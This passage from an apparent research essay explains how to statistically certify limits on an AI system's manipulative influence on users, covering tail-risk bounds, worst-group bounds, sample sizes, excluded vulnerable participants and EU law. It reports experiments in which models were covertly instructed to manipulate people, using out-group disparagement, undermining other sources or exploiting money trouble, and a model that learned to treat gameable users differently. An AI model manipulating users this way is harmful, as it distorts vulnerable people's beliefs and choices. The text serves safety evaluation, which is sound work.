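Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 people shows how these limits affect real data. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over the one-sided information cards, and rated their view again. The researchers call the instruction to use manipulative tactics "explicit steering" and the covert goal alone "non-explicit steering". In non-explicit steering, they also told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Each condition had about a third of the participants.

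The experiments covered three domains in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). In public policy, participants considered a proposed policy and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then could ask for professional advice and stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

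The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if someone crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards favoured. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who already leaned that way, or was neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The table gives the odds of each outcome with the AI divided by the odds with the cards. Each pair lists explicit steering first. A dagger marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1, the value for no difference.

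| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Flipped belief | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Signing a petition or seeking advice | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committing money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI's effects on beliefs were by far the largest in finance. In health, the AI under non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

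Some manipulative tactics, such as disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information, were associated with more belief change, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. In public policy, using tactics more often (in 30.3% of replies rather than 8.8%) did not produce significantly larger effects. In health, explicit steering flipped significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering, and in both health and finance it strengthened more beliefs. The researchers did not count tactics in health or finance, so the weak link between tactics and effects may be particular to public policy.

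Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show that people in some countries changed their minds or acted more often, but not that the AI's effect relative to the cards differed there.

Kallus's bounds can turn the study's published counts into a range for the share of people, among those who began on the opposite side, who would flip after talking to the AI but not after reading the cards. In finance, 153 of 435 (35%) flipped with the cards and 327 of 502 (65%) flipped with the explicitly steered model, so that share is between 30% and 65%, ignoring sampling error. In health, 46% flipped with the cards and 41% with the non-explicitly steered model. The AI looks slightly less persuasive there, but the share whom only the AI would flip could still be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

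### What before-and-after scores show

Each participant gave a score before and after, but the average change among the 1% who changed most is not the AI's average influence on the 1% it affected most. Many people change without the AI, including the 35% in finance who flipped after reading cards. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, warn of a similar mistake in psychiatric trials. Differences between two measurements also include errors and ordinary fluctuation, and people with an extreme first score tend to be closer to the average the second time.

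Counting the people who cross a cut-off, such as those who "flipped", can also make a uniform effect look like an effect on only some people. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (Liu, Senn and Howard, 2025) simulated a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that slowed every patient's decline by exactly half a point. The share of patients whose decline exceeded a threshold was about 15 percentage points lower in the treated group. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the drug helped only about 15% of patients. In the DeepMind study, a person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as flipped, but one who moves from 5 to 49 does not. The odds ratios therefore show that the AI moved more people across the cut-off, but not how far it moved anyone.

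Before-and-after scores can still reveal something about the tail. The AI's influence on a person is the change they show with the AI minus the change they would have shown with the baseline, because the starting score cancels out. *What's the Harm?* includes bounds for outcomes on a scale, which an evaluator can apply to these changes. Suppose that 6% of AI users move by more than 50 points towards a harmful belief, while only 1% of card readers move by more than 10. At least 5% of users must then move over 40 points further with the AI than they would have with the cards. The calculation needs the full distribution of changes in each condition, which counts of flipped and strengthened beliefs do not provide.

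The most susceptible users may also be missing from the sample. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The company is still exploring how to ethically test conversations that touch on deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible.

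### Testing the same person repeatedly

Another approach is to give the same person the AI and the baseline in turn. Holland explains that this works if the response to each does not depend on when it is given, and if the first exposure does not affect the response to the second. Both assumptions are plausible for a simple device such as a light switch. Medical researchers use this approach in *N-of-1 trials*, in which one patient alternates between two treatments many times.

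*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under the simplest assumptions, the difference between a person's average score with and without the treatment in such a trial is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's average effect on that person. The effect at any one moment remains unknown. If an AI moves someone by 0.40 in one session out of ten and not at all in the others, the average effect on that person is only 0.04.

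The estimates are also noisy. Suppose a person's score fluctuates between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each person completes 20 sessions, half of them with the AI. Each personal estimate then has a standard error of about 0.045. Even if the AI influenced nobody, the highest 1% of estimates would average about 0.12. This noise tends to make the tail look worse than it is, whereas averaging by traits has the opposite effect. This follows from the theorem in *Treatment Effect Risk*, with each person treated as a separate group. If the trial's assumptions hold and enough people take part, a low average among the highest estimates is therefore evidence that the AI's average influence was high for few people.

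Alternating a person between AI and baseline sessions usually doesn't reveal how much the AI influenced their beliefs, because the effect of one session can last into the next. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of comparing two vaccines that confer lifelong immunity. Once a patient has had the first, it is too late to measure what the second would have done. A successful argument may have a similarly lasting effect. Suppose the AI permanently moves a person's belief from 0.30 to 0.70 in their first session with it. If the AI comes first, all the scores are 0.70 and the estimated influence is zero. If the baseline comes first in a trial of four sessions, the AI sessions average 0.70 and the baseline sessions 0.50, so the estimate is 0.20, half the true influence of 0.40. Randomising the order does not help, since both orders give too low a figure.

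Other assumptions can fail. Earlier answers may affect later ones, beliefs may drift over time, and an event such as a news story may affect several sessions in a row. *Personalized Oncology* (2025) assumed that all of these problems, along with carryover, were present in its own data on a single patient. Researchers can test whether a person's scores under the same condition change over time, but Piccininni and colleagues warn that the test can easily miss a change. Norbury and Seymour doubt that the effects of psychological therapy fully wear off between sessions, and the effects of a persuasive conversation may also persist.

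Evaluators could use an unrelated topic in each session, so that a new belief about one medicine would not affect the next score. But they would then measure a person's general susceptibility instead of the influence on a particular belief, and one session could still change how much the person trusted the AI in later ones. The design works best for small decisions with short-lived effects, such as choosing between two similar products, and worst for lasting changes in belief, which are likely to do more harm.

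## How many users must be tested to certify a tail

Even if evaluators could solve this problem and measure the AI's influence on each person they tested, they would test only a fraction of its users and might miss the ones it affects most. How many people they need to test depends heavily on the statistical method, but no number is enough if the trial excludes the people most at risk.

In what follows, influence runs from 0 to 1 and negative influence counts as zero.

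### From a sample to a bound on CVaR

*Quantile Risk Control* describes a general way to turn a sample of losses into an upper bound on CVaR. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the scale has a maximum and that the sample comes at random from the population the guarantee covers. The original experiments concern classifiers of images and text, but the same steps work for influence on users:

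1. Sort the measured influences from smallest to largest.
2. For each one, calculate a minimum for the share of all users with that much influence or less. Choose these minimums so that, with 95% confidence, they all hold at once.
3. Build the most pessimistic distribution that respects the minimums. Anyone who could fall between two measured values goes to the higher one, and anyone who could lie beyond the largest goes to the top of the scale.
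4. Calculate the CVaR of that distribution.

The result is a valid bound because raising people's influence cannot lower CVaR. It holds for every α at once, so evaluators may choose α after seeing the data.

Step 2 can use several different bounds. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality allows the same margin of error everywhere in the distribution. For *n* people and an error probability δ, the margin is

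√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

which is 0.0122 for 10,000 people and 95% confidence. Take the earlier system that moves 2% of users by 0.40 and the rest by 0.01, and suppose the sample has exactly these proportions. The DKW bound must allow for another 1.22% of users at the top of the scale. The most affected 5% would then consist of 1.22% at 1, 2% at 0.40 and 1.78% at 0.01. Their average is 0.41, although the true CVaR is 0.166.

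Unlike the DKW bound, which uses the same margin everywhere, the Berk–Jones bound uses a margin that shrinks towards the ends of the distribution, where a sample estimates population shares more precisely. With a sample of 10,000 people, the share of the population above the middle measurement varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.01 percentage points for the share above the largest measurement.

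In one experiment, *Quantile Risk Control* used 500 photographs to bound a classifier's average loss on the worst 10% of images. The actual loss was about 0.21. The Berk–Jones bound guaranteed a loss of at most 0.453, and a version that concentrates on the tail lowered this to 0.419. The DKW bound was 1, the maximum possible loss.

### Ten thousand users and no harm

Suppose evaluators test 10,000 randomly chosen users and find no harmful influence on any of them. The DKW margin still allows for maximum harm to 1.22% of all users. Because that is more than 1%, the bound on CVaR at α = 1% is 1, the highest possible value, so it guarantees nothing.

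A simpler calculation gives a much tighter bound. If the system harms a share *p* of users, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 10,000, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. So if a test of 10,000 users finds none harmed, we can say with 95% confidence that the system harms at most 0.03% of users. Even if each harmed user suffers the maximum harm of 1, CVaR at α = 1% is at most 0.0003/0.01 = 0.03.

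The four steps produce this *exact binomial* bound if step 2 uses only the largest measurement. Berk–Jones has to hold for all 10,000 measurements together, so its bound is somewhat weaker. It must lie between 0.03 and 0.12. The upper figure comes from dividing the 5% error probability equally among the measurements.

When a sample contains no harmed users, no method can do noticeably better than the exact binomial bound. A system that fully harms 0.029% of users has a CVaR of 0.029, and a random sample of 10,000 users would include none of them in 5.5% of trials. Any method that certified a CVaR below 0.029 after such a sample would therefore be wrong about this system more than 5% of the time.

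Small changes in the test can raise the bound considerably. One harmed participant raises it to 0.047, and a second raises it to 0.063, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. If a developer tests 20 versions of a system and releases one that harmed no participants, the error probability has to cover all 20 tests, which raises the bound to 0.06. Real measurements will rarely be exactly zero, so evaluators can decide in advance to ignore shifts of up to 0.01. If they find none larger, the bound is 0.04.

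The same sample size gives a much weaker bound for a smaller tail. At α = 0.1%, a clean sample of 10,000 people gives a bound of 0.30, and returning to 0.03 takes 100,000 people. Certifying a limit of *c* takes about 3/(αc) people with a clean sample and about 1.5/(αc)² with DKW.

| Limit on CVaR | Clean sample needed (exact binomial) | Clean sample needed (DKW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at α = 1% | 6,000 | 6 million |
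| 0.05 at α = 1/300 | 18,000 | 54 million |
| 0.05 at α = 0.1% | 60,000 | 600 million |
| 0.01 at α = 0.01% | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

The last row is the earlier example, which allows at most 1,000 fully harmed users in a billion. Three million people is far more than have been tested in any manipulation experiment so far. Google DeepMind's study had about 370 people in each condition of each experiment, and a clean result from that many would bound CVaR at α = 1% by about 0.8.

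Researchers also apply exact binomial intervals to the text that models produce. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are very rare, ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on their probability. The paper proposes steering the model towards harmful outputs to raise this bound. This helps prove that a model is dangerous, but a safety guarantee depends on the upper bound.

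### Results for language models

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) used the four-step method to choose a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every query, from 20 candidates using 3,500 user queries. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would score 0.05 or less for toxicity on an automatic classifier's scale from 0 to 1. The prompt with the most helpful replies failed this requirement on new queries. Asked about sabotaging a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under that prompt but refused under the most helpful prompt that passed. The requirement limits only a quantile, so it doesn't limit how toxic the remaining replies can be.

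*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits CVaR itself. Its procedure generates several replies, discards any whose automatic toxicity score is above a threshold, and declines to answer if none are left. The threshold is set using prompts for which human ratings are also available, to keep the CVaR of human ratings below a target. In tests with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, versions based on DKW and Berk–Jones met every target but were stricter than necessary, especially for small tails. The paper's own version also met the targets, came closer to them and discarded fewer replies. A second classifier supplied the "human" ratings in these tests, so the experiment checks the statistics but not whether people would agree with the scores.

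The new version is less strict because it estimates CVaR directly and adds a margin based on the normal distribution. That margin is reliable only for large samples. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the method with 200 calibration examples and a 90% confidence target, and it kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of trials. The problem is worse when nobody in the sample shows any harm, because the formula then puts both CVaR and the margin at zero, and evaluators could certify a system as perfectly safe after testing ten people. The theorem behind the method excludes this case by assuming a continuous distribution, but tests of a mostly harmless system would come close to it.

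Shi and colleagues propose a method that is valid for small samples. The sorted losses from *n* examples divide the scale into *n* + 1 intervals, and every way of distributing a batch of future cases among those intervals is equally likely, whatever the underlying distribution. The method assigns each future case the highest loss in its interval, then finds a CVaR value that at least 90% of these arrangements stay at or below. In trials, the method kept CVaR within the limit 93–96% of the time. On photographs, the gap between the actual CVaR and the target of 0.40 was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for Berk–Jones. The tests covered images and the emotions expressed in online comments, not chatbot replies. When testing finds no failures, the method cannot give a tighter bound than the exact binomial one.

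All of these guarantees can fail if conditions change after the test. To handle such changes, the method in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the toxicity threshold after every round according to that round's loss. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the target was an average loss of 0.10 over the worst 15% of rounds (the CVaR). The CVaR stayed close to this target even when the researchers gradually made the candidate replies more toxic or varied their toxicity abruptly. A fixed threshold set on the first 1,000 examples was much stricter than necessary.

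This method requires no assumptions about how conditions change, but its guarantee is weak for small tails. For a 1% tail after 10,000 rounds, the theorem allows CVaR to exceed the target by about 25, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reducing that allowance to 0.05 would take about 2.6 billion rounds. The method also requires measuring each round's loss before the next round begins. A classifier can score toxicity immediately, but nobody can measure a conversation's influence on someone's beliefs that way. The tails in these experiments consist of prompts or replies, not people, as in the work of Abhishek and colleagues.

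### When trials leave out the people at risk

Every fixed-sample bound above requires the people in the test to resemble the people who will use the system. Manipulation experiments often deliberately violate this requirement, for good ethical reasons. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option. In emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8% with a neutral one.

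Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was undergoing treatment, to protect participants. Even among the rest, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in financial decisions. The excluded people may well be more susceptible, but the trial has no data on them.

If a trial excludes a share *e* of users, its data are compatible with full harm to all of them, which alone would make CVaR equal to *e*/α. Excluding 1% of users therefore makes any guarantee at α = 1% vacuous, however many other people take part. Excluding one user in 300, roughly the frequency of severe vulnerability that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations, raises the CVaR bound after 10,000 clean results from 0.03 to 0.36.

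Tighter bounds require an assumption about the missing people. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies yes-or-no outcomes that are missing for part of a population, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. It proves that even unlimited data of this kind can leave CVaR undetermined. It then assumes that the odds of the outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between observed and missing people with the same recorded traits, and derives the exact range of possible CVaR values. For example, if Γ = 2 and half of the observed people with certain traits have the outcome, the share among missing people with those traits must be between a third and two thirds.

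Mansouri compared three models for predicting default, using a lender's records from 2012. Among applicants who had received loans, one model had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% of cases, at 0.661. Across all applicants, the same model had the highest estimated loss on this measure, at 0.813. That estimate relies on extrapolation, since no applicant with a recorded credit score below 660 had received a loan, but it illustrates how the model that ranks best among people who pass a screen can rank worst for the whole population.

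The approach corrects poorly for screening in manipulation trials, for two reasons. It requires every kind of person to have some chance of being in the data, but a strict health exclusion gives some people no chance. It also multiplies the observed odds of harm, so if none of the healthy volunteers in a trial is harmed, the calculation implies, for any finite Γ, that nobody outside the trial with the same recorded traits would be harmed either.

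### Oversampling and reweighting

A trial that can ethically include vulnerable people could recruit more of them than their share of the population and give each a smaller weight in the analysis. A random sample of 10,000 contains about 33 people from a group that makes up one user in 300. If none of the 33 is harmed, the system could still be harming up to 8.7% of the group. If the trial includes 3,000 members of the group and none is harmed, that limit falls to 0.1%.

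But oversampling leaves fewer places for other users. With only 7,000 other participants, the largest share of other users who could be suffering undetected harm rises from 0.030% to 0.043%. Oversampling therefore works when evaluators know who is susceptible, but it slightly weakens protection for susceptible people they haven't identified.

Reweighting can also correct for a trial that recruited too few vulnerable people, but it makes the result less precise. Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of query is in the target population than in the test data, then randomly discard test cases so that the rest match the target. The expected number of cases left is the original number divided by the largest weight. If vulnerable people's share of the trial were a tenth of their share of the system's users, the largest weight would be about 10. A trial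 of 10,000 participants would then keep about 1,000, and a clean result would bound CVaR at α = 1% by 0.30 instead of 0.03.

Zollo and colleagues tested the correction by using ordinary queries to bound the median toxicity of replies to deliberately provocative ones. The uncorrected bound failed because it was 0.00078, below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was more than 18 times the actual value. The method assumes that a given query leads to the same distribution of losses in both populations. Applied to manipulation, this means that people with the same recorded traits must be equally susceptible whether or not they volunteer for experiments.

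Reweighting is easier for a model's outputs than for its users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes making an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful replies more often, then sampling its replies and reweighting them to estimate how often the original would produce harmful ones. The weights can be calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to each reply. There is no comparable way to calculate the probability that a particular person will use a chatbot.

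### Simulated users

Language models that simulate users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, would let evaluators test vulnerable characters without endangering anyone. Evaluators can also reset a simulated user, which they can't do with a human participant, and run the same conversation with the baseline to get both of the outcomes that define individual influence.

Simulation also makes large samples easy to obtain. If a test on a million simulated users found no harm, it would bound CVaR at α = 1% by 0.0003, but only for the population that the simulator generates. Sabour and colleagues object that AI systems playing human users lack the changing beliefs and emotions, and the sense of what is at stake, that affect how susceptible real people are. If the simulator fails to reproduce the reactions of even 1% of real users, the same arithmetic applies as for a trial that excludes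 them. Simulated users are better suited to finding harmful behaviour, which evaluators can then examine directly, than to certifying that there is none.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Evaluators might instead use the most affected people in a modest sample to predict how much worse the effects would be in a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for queries in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each query would make a model behave undesirably, such as by giving instructions for producing a dangerous chemical. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that if these probabilities are suitably transformed, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls roughly in a straight line at the highest levels. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it.

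Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These forecasts are useful, but a 95% confidence bound would have to be too low no more than 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues gave no measure of uncertainty and did not test what happens when queries after release differ from the sample.

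To apply the method to people, we would replace each query's probability with the system's measured influence on a person. This could work if susceptibility varies smoothly, so that the most affected users are extreme versions of everyone else. It would fail if they form a separate group, like the gameable users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat differently. Suppose a system fully harms 0.05% of users and barely affects the rest. A random sample of 1,000 users has a 61% chance of including none of the harmed ones, in which case the ten highest measurements would not reveal that they exist.

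## Limiting the effect on the worst-off group

A limit on the most affected 1% of users depends on how far the system moved each person, which no experiment observes. The average influence on a group is much easier to measure. A *worst-group bound* names some groups, such as teenagers or people in debt, and limits the average influence in whichever of them is worst off:

highest average influence in any named group ≤ c

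With c = 0.05, the system may not move any named group by more than 0.05 on average, however small the group is. This can protect a small group better than CVaR does. For a group that makes up one user in 300, the earlier CVaR limit permits an average of up to 0.15, and naming the group lowers that maximum to 0.05.

### From a training method to a guarantee

The bound comes from *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), a family of methods that guard against the worst population in a stated set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied *group DRO* in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mix of the named groups. The average over a mix cannot exceed the average in its worst-off group, so guarding against the worst single group guards against every mix. A worst-group bound therefore still holds if a product becomes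 popular with teenagers, as long as the new teenagers resemble the ones in the test.

Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train classifiers, and their results show that this training does not certify how well a classifier will perform for the worst-off group. One classifier judged from photographs whether celebrities had blond or dark hair. After training for the worst-off group, it classified every training photograph correctly. On new photographs it was right 94.7% of the time overall but only 41.1% in the worst group, no better than a classifier trained for average performance. A much stronger penalty against memorising the training data raised the worst-group figure to 86.7%. A developer who has trained a system to protect the worst-off group therefore still has to measure its effect on people outside the training data.

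### What a trial can estimate, and at what cost

A randomised trial can estimate a group's average influence for the same reason it can estimate the overall average. For teenagers, for example, evaluators calculate the difference between the average score of those who used the AI and the average score of those who got the baseline. Before the conversation starts, evaluators must record the traits that define the groups. If they instead compared people who said afterwards that they trusted the assistant, the AI might have changed who belonged to that group, and the AI and baseline sides would no longer be alike.

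To certify several groups, evaluators can calculate a 95% upper limit on each group's average and report the highest. The reported figure is too low only if the limit for the worst-off group is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time however many groups there are. This guarantee holds only if evaluators choose the groups in advance, so a developer who drops a group after seeing a bad result loses it.

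However, testing more groups makes a safe system more likely to fail, because chance alone can push one of the estimates too high. Suppose a system moves every group by 0.0178 on average, the limit is 0.05, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, as the belief changes did in the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The table shows how many people a trial needs for this system to have an 80% chance of passing, with participants divided equally among the groups and between the AI and the baseline.

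| Yes-or-no traits | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,060 | 24,500 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,550 | 291,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6,430 | 6.6 million |

Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments had about 370 people in each condition, half the number needed for even the first row. The required number grows mostly because the number of groups doubles with each added yes-or-no trait.

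No test can avoid this growth if it has to detect a problem in any single group. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied tests of whether a classifier's performance in some group differs from the average by at least ε. They proved that, with random samples and equally common groups, a reliable test needs a number of people at least proportional to the number of groups divided by ε².

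They then weakened the requirement by testing for a large average gap across a fixed share of the groups, such as the worst quarter, instead of the largest single gap. For a fixed ε, the number of people needed then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Fewer people are needed because the test uses pairs of people from the same group to estimate how much the group averages vary overall, without accurately estimating each group's performance. If evaluators can choose which groups to sample and no group is too large, the number of people need not grow with the number of groups.

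The weaker test can easily miss harm to one group. Suppose an AI moves one of 1,024 equally large groups by 0.40 and the others by 0.01. The average gap across the worst quarter of groups is only about 0.002. A system that harmed every group equally would have no gaps, so evaluators would also need a limit on the overall average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no outcomes in a single condition, so the results would need to be adapted for a trial comparing an AI with a baseline.

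### When the named groups miss the people harmed

In the earlier example, a system moves 2% of users by 0.40 and the rest by 0.01. If those susceptible users are spread evenly over the named groups, each group contains 2% of them and has an average of 0.0178. The worst-group bound then gives the same answer as a limit on the overall average. It helps only if one of the named groups contains a much higher proportion of susceptible people:

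| Susceptible share of the group | Group's average influence | Within a limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0178 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.0295 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.049 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.088 | No |
| 100% | 0.40 | No |

A group breaks the limit only if more than 10.3% of its members are susceptible, about five times the overall rate. Grouping people by a trait that only doubles or triples their risk will not reveal the problem, even with unlimited data.

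Finding one highly susceptible group may not be enough either. Suppose the group that is 20% susceptible makes up only 1% of users and so contains a tenth of all susceptible people. A developer could pass the test by making the assistant harmless to that group, while it still moved the remaining susceptible people, 1.8% of all users, by 0.40.

The bound limits only the average effect within each group. A limit of 0.05 still allows the system to move 5% of every group across the entire scale, and benefits to some members can offset harm to others.

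Evaluators can also miss harm when they check traits one at a time. Suppose half of users are young and half are lonely, with loneliness equally common among young and old. An assistant moves lonely young people and older people who are not lonely by 0.10, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.05 among the young, the old, the lonely and the not lonely, so all four groups meet the limit, even though the average is 0.10 in two of the four combinations of age and loneliness. Fairness researchers call this problem *gerrymandering*. Checking every combination solves it, but requires the much larger samples in the first table.

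### Vulnerable groups in EU law

Legislators have already given some groups special protection. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A separate ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the victims are. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent website about the Act.

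The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies to a system with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a developer cannot escape it merely by showing good intentions. But the Act sets no numerical limit on influence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help with interpretation, but they are not binding, and authorities must assess each case individually, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*.

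EU consumer law comes closer to a worst-group bound. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant. They instead consider the average member of an identifiable group if that group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Courts apply these standards by judgement rather than by calculating a statistical mean, so an experiment could inform a decision but not settle it.

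These categories are a sensible starting point for a list of groups, but they are broad. Suppose 4% of people over 65 are susceptible, twice the rate among other users. The average influence on them in the running example would be 0.0256, well within a limit of 0.05. The AI Act's list also omits loneliness, bereavement and low self-esteem, the last of which Sabour and colleagues linked to harmful financial decisions. It does cover money trouble, which instructed models exploited in tests by Jiang and colleagues.

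Some of the categories are also hard to record. Most people will tell an evaluator their age, but fewer may disclose a disability or a debt. If those who don't disclose are more susceptible, the group's measured average will be too low.

### Finding the worst-off group from the data

Evaluators don't have to name the groups. They can record many traits and search for the worst-off group that those traits define, provided that it makes up at least a share α of users. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed a method for doing this with the average effect of a treatment. Applied to a manipulation trial, it works roughly as follows:

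1. Divide the participants at random into three parts.
2. Use two parts to train a model that predicts a person's score from their traits, both with the AI and with the baseline. The difference is the predicted influence.
3. In the remaining part, select the share α of people with the highest predicted influence.
4. Use the actual scores of the selected people to correct the predictions.
5. Repeat with each part held back in turn, and average the results.

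Testing the selection on people whose data were not used to fit the model prevents chance patterns from being mistaken for susceptible groups. A randomised trial meets two of the method's main assumptions: that no hidden factor affects who gets the AI, and that people with any combination of traits could be assigned to either condition. The method also assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which could be false if participants discuss what the AI told them.

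Jeong and Namkoong tested the method on a wording experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll. Some respondents were asked whether the country spent too much on "welfare", and others were asked the same question about "assistance to the poor". The data covered 20,783 answers and 22 traits, including education, party and attitudes towards Black people. The wording had a significant effect even in the least affected subpopulation comprising 20% of respondents. Estimates for people with particular traits differed by a factor of up to 25 depending on the prediction method, but the estimate for the least affected subpopulation stayed fairly stable. A guarantee against manipulation would instead concern the most affected subpopulation, and the same method can estimate the effect there.

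The researchers also derived the required sample size. To detect a difference of ε with 80% probability, using a test that wrongly certifies an unsafe system at most 5% of the time, a trial needs at least

n = 6.2 × σ_α² / ε²

people, where σ_α² measures how noisy the estimate is and grows as α shrinks. With the numbers behind the first table, and traits that explain little of the variation in scores, this comes to at least 1,500/α people. That means 15,000 for α = 10% and 150,000 for α = 1%. A random sample would have to be about as large to test a single named group of the same size, so in principle the search itself adds little to the cost.

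In practice, the prediction model also has to identify the people the system affects most. If it misses them, the method measures the average influence on a less affected group, and the system looks safer than it is. The formula for the margin of error assumes that predicted influence varies smoothly around the cut-off. This assumption fails when many people have the same predicted influence, as they would if the system influenced nobody.

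Even a perfect search cannot find differences between people with identical recorded traits, which is why, as Kallus proved, averages by trait can understate the true tail. This affects α*, the smallest share at which a system meets a given limit, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. For the system that harms 2% of users, the true value at a limit of 0.05 was 19.5%, but the value that evaluators would report, even with unlimited data, depends on what they recorded:

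| Recorded traits | Highest group average | Reported α* |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex, both unrelated to susceptibility | 0.0178 | 0 |
| Whether a user is in the loneliest fifth | 0.049 | 0 |
| Whether a user is in the loneliest tenth | 0.088 | 19.5% |

The last two rows assume that all the susceptible users are in the loneliest tenth. Recording loneliness more coarsely, with nothing else changed, turns a bad certificate into a perfect one. An α* therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the list of traits and how finely the evaluators recorded them.

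Within these limits, the search can reveal problems that an average hides. Li and colleagues applied it to four models that identify buildings and land use in satellite images. All had an accuracy of about 60% on images from before 2014. The best model had the lowest average loss on those images, 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a model based on CLIP, a large image-and-text model. But the CLIP model did best in the worst-case subpopulations, defined by information such as region and year. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had the lower loss, 2.84 against 2.94. The gap was much wider for images from Africa, at 3.08 against 4.46. In the warfarin data, the worst-off 5% of patients had prediction errors up to six times the average with each of four models.

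Those evaluators could observe the loss on every image and patient, so they could have used groups as narrow as they liked. In a manipulation trial, the groups can only be as narrow as the recorded traits allow. Small groups are also hard to measure. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove are proportional to 1/α, so reducing α from 5% to 1% makes them five times as wide.

Jeong and Namkoong warn that the worst case over all recorded traits may be too pessimistic if only a few of those traits are likely to change in the population. They suggest restricting the search to those few. This makes sense if next year's users may differ from this year's, but if the aim is to prevent harm to current users, the restriction would leave real people with unusual combinations of traits unprotected.

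### Guarding against every nearby population

Another version of DRO uses no traits. It covers every population that is close enough to the observed one, including populations in which badly affected people are much more common. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) measures closeness by the *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average of (k − 1)² over the original population, where k is how many times as common each kind of person is in the new population as in the original. All populations with a divergence of at most r form a "ball" of radius r.

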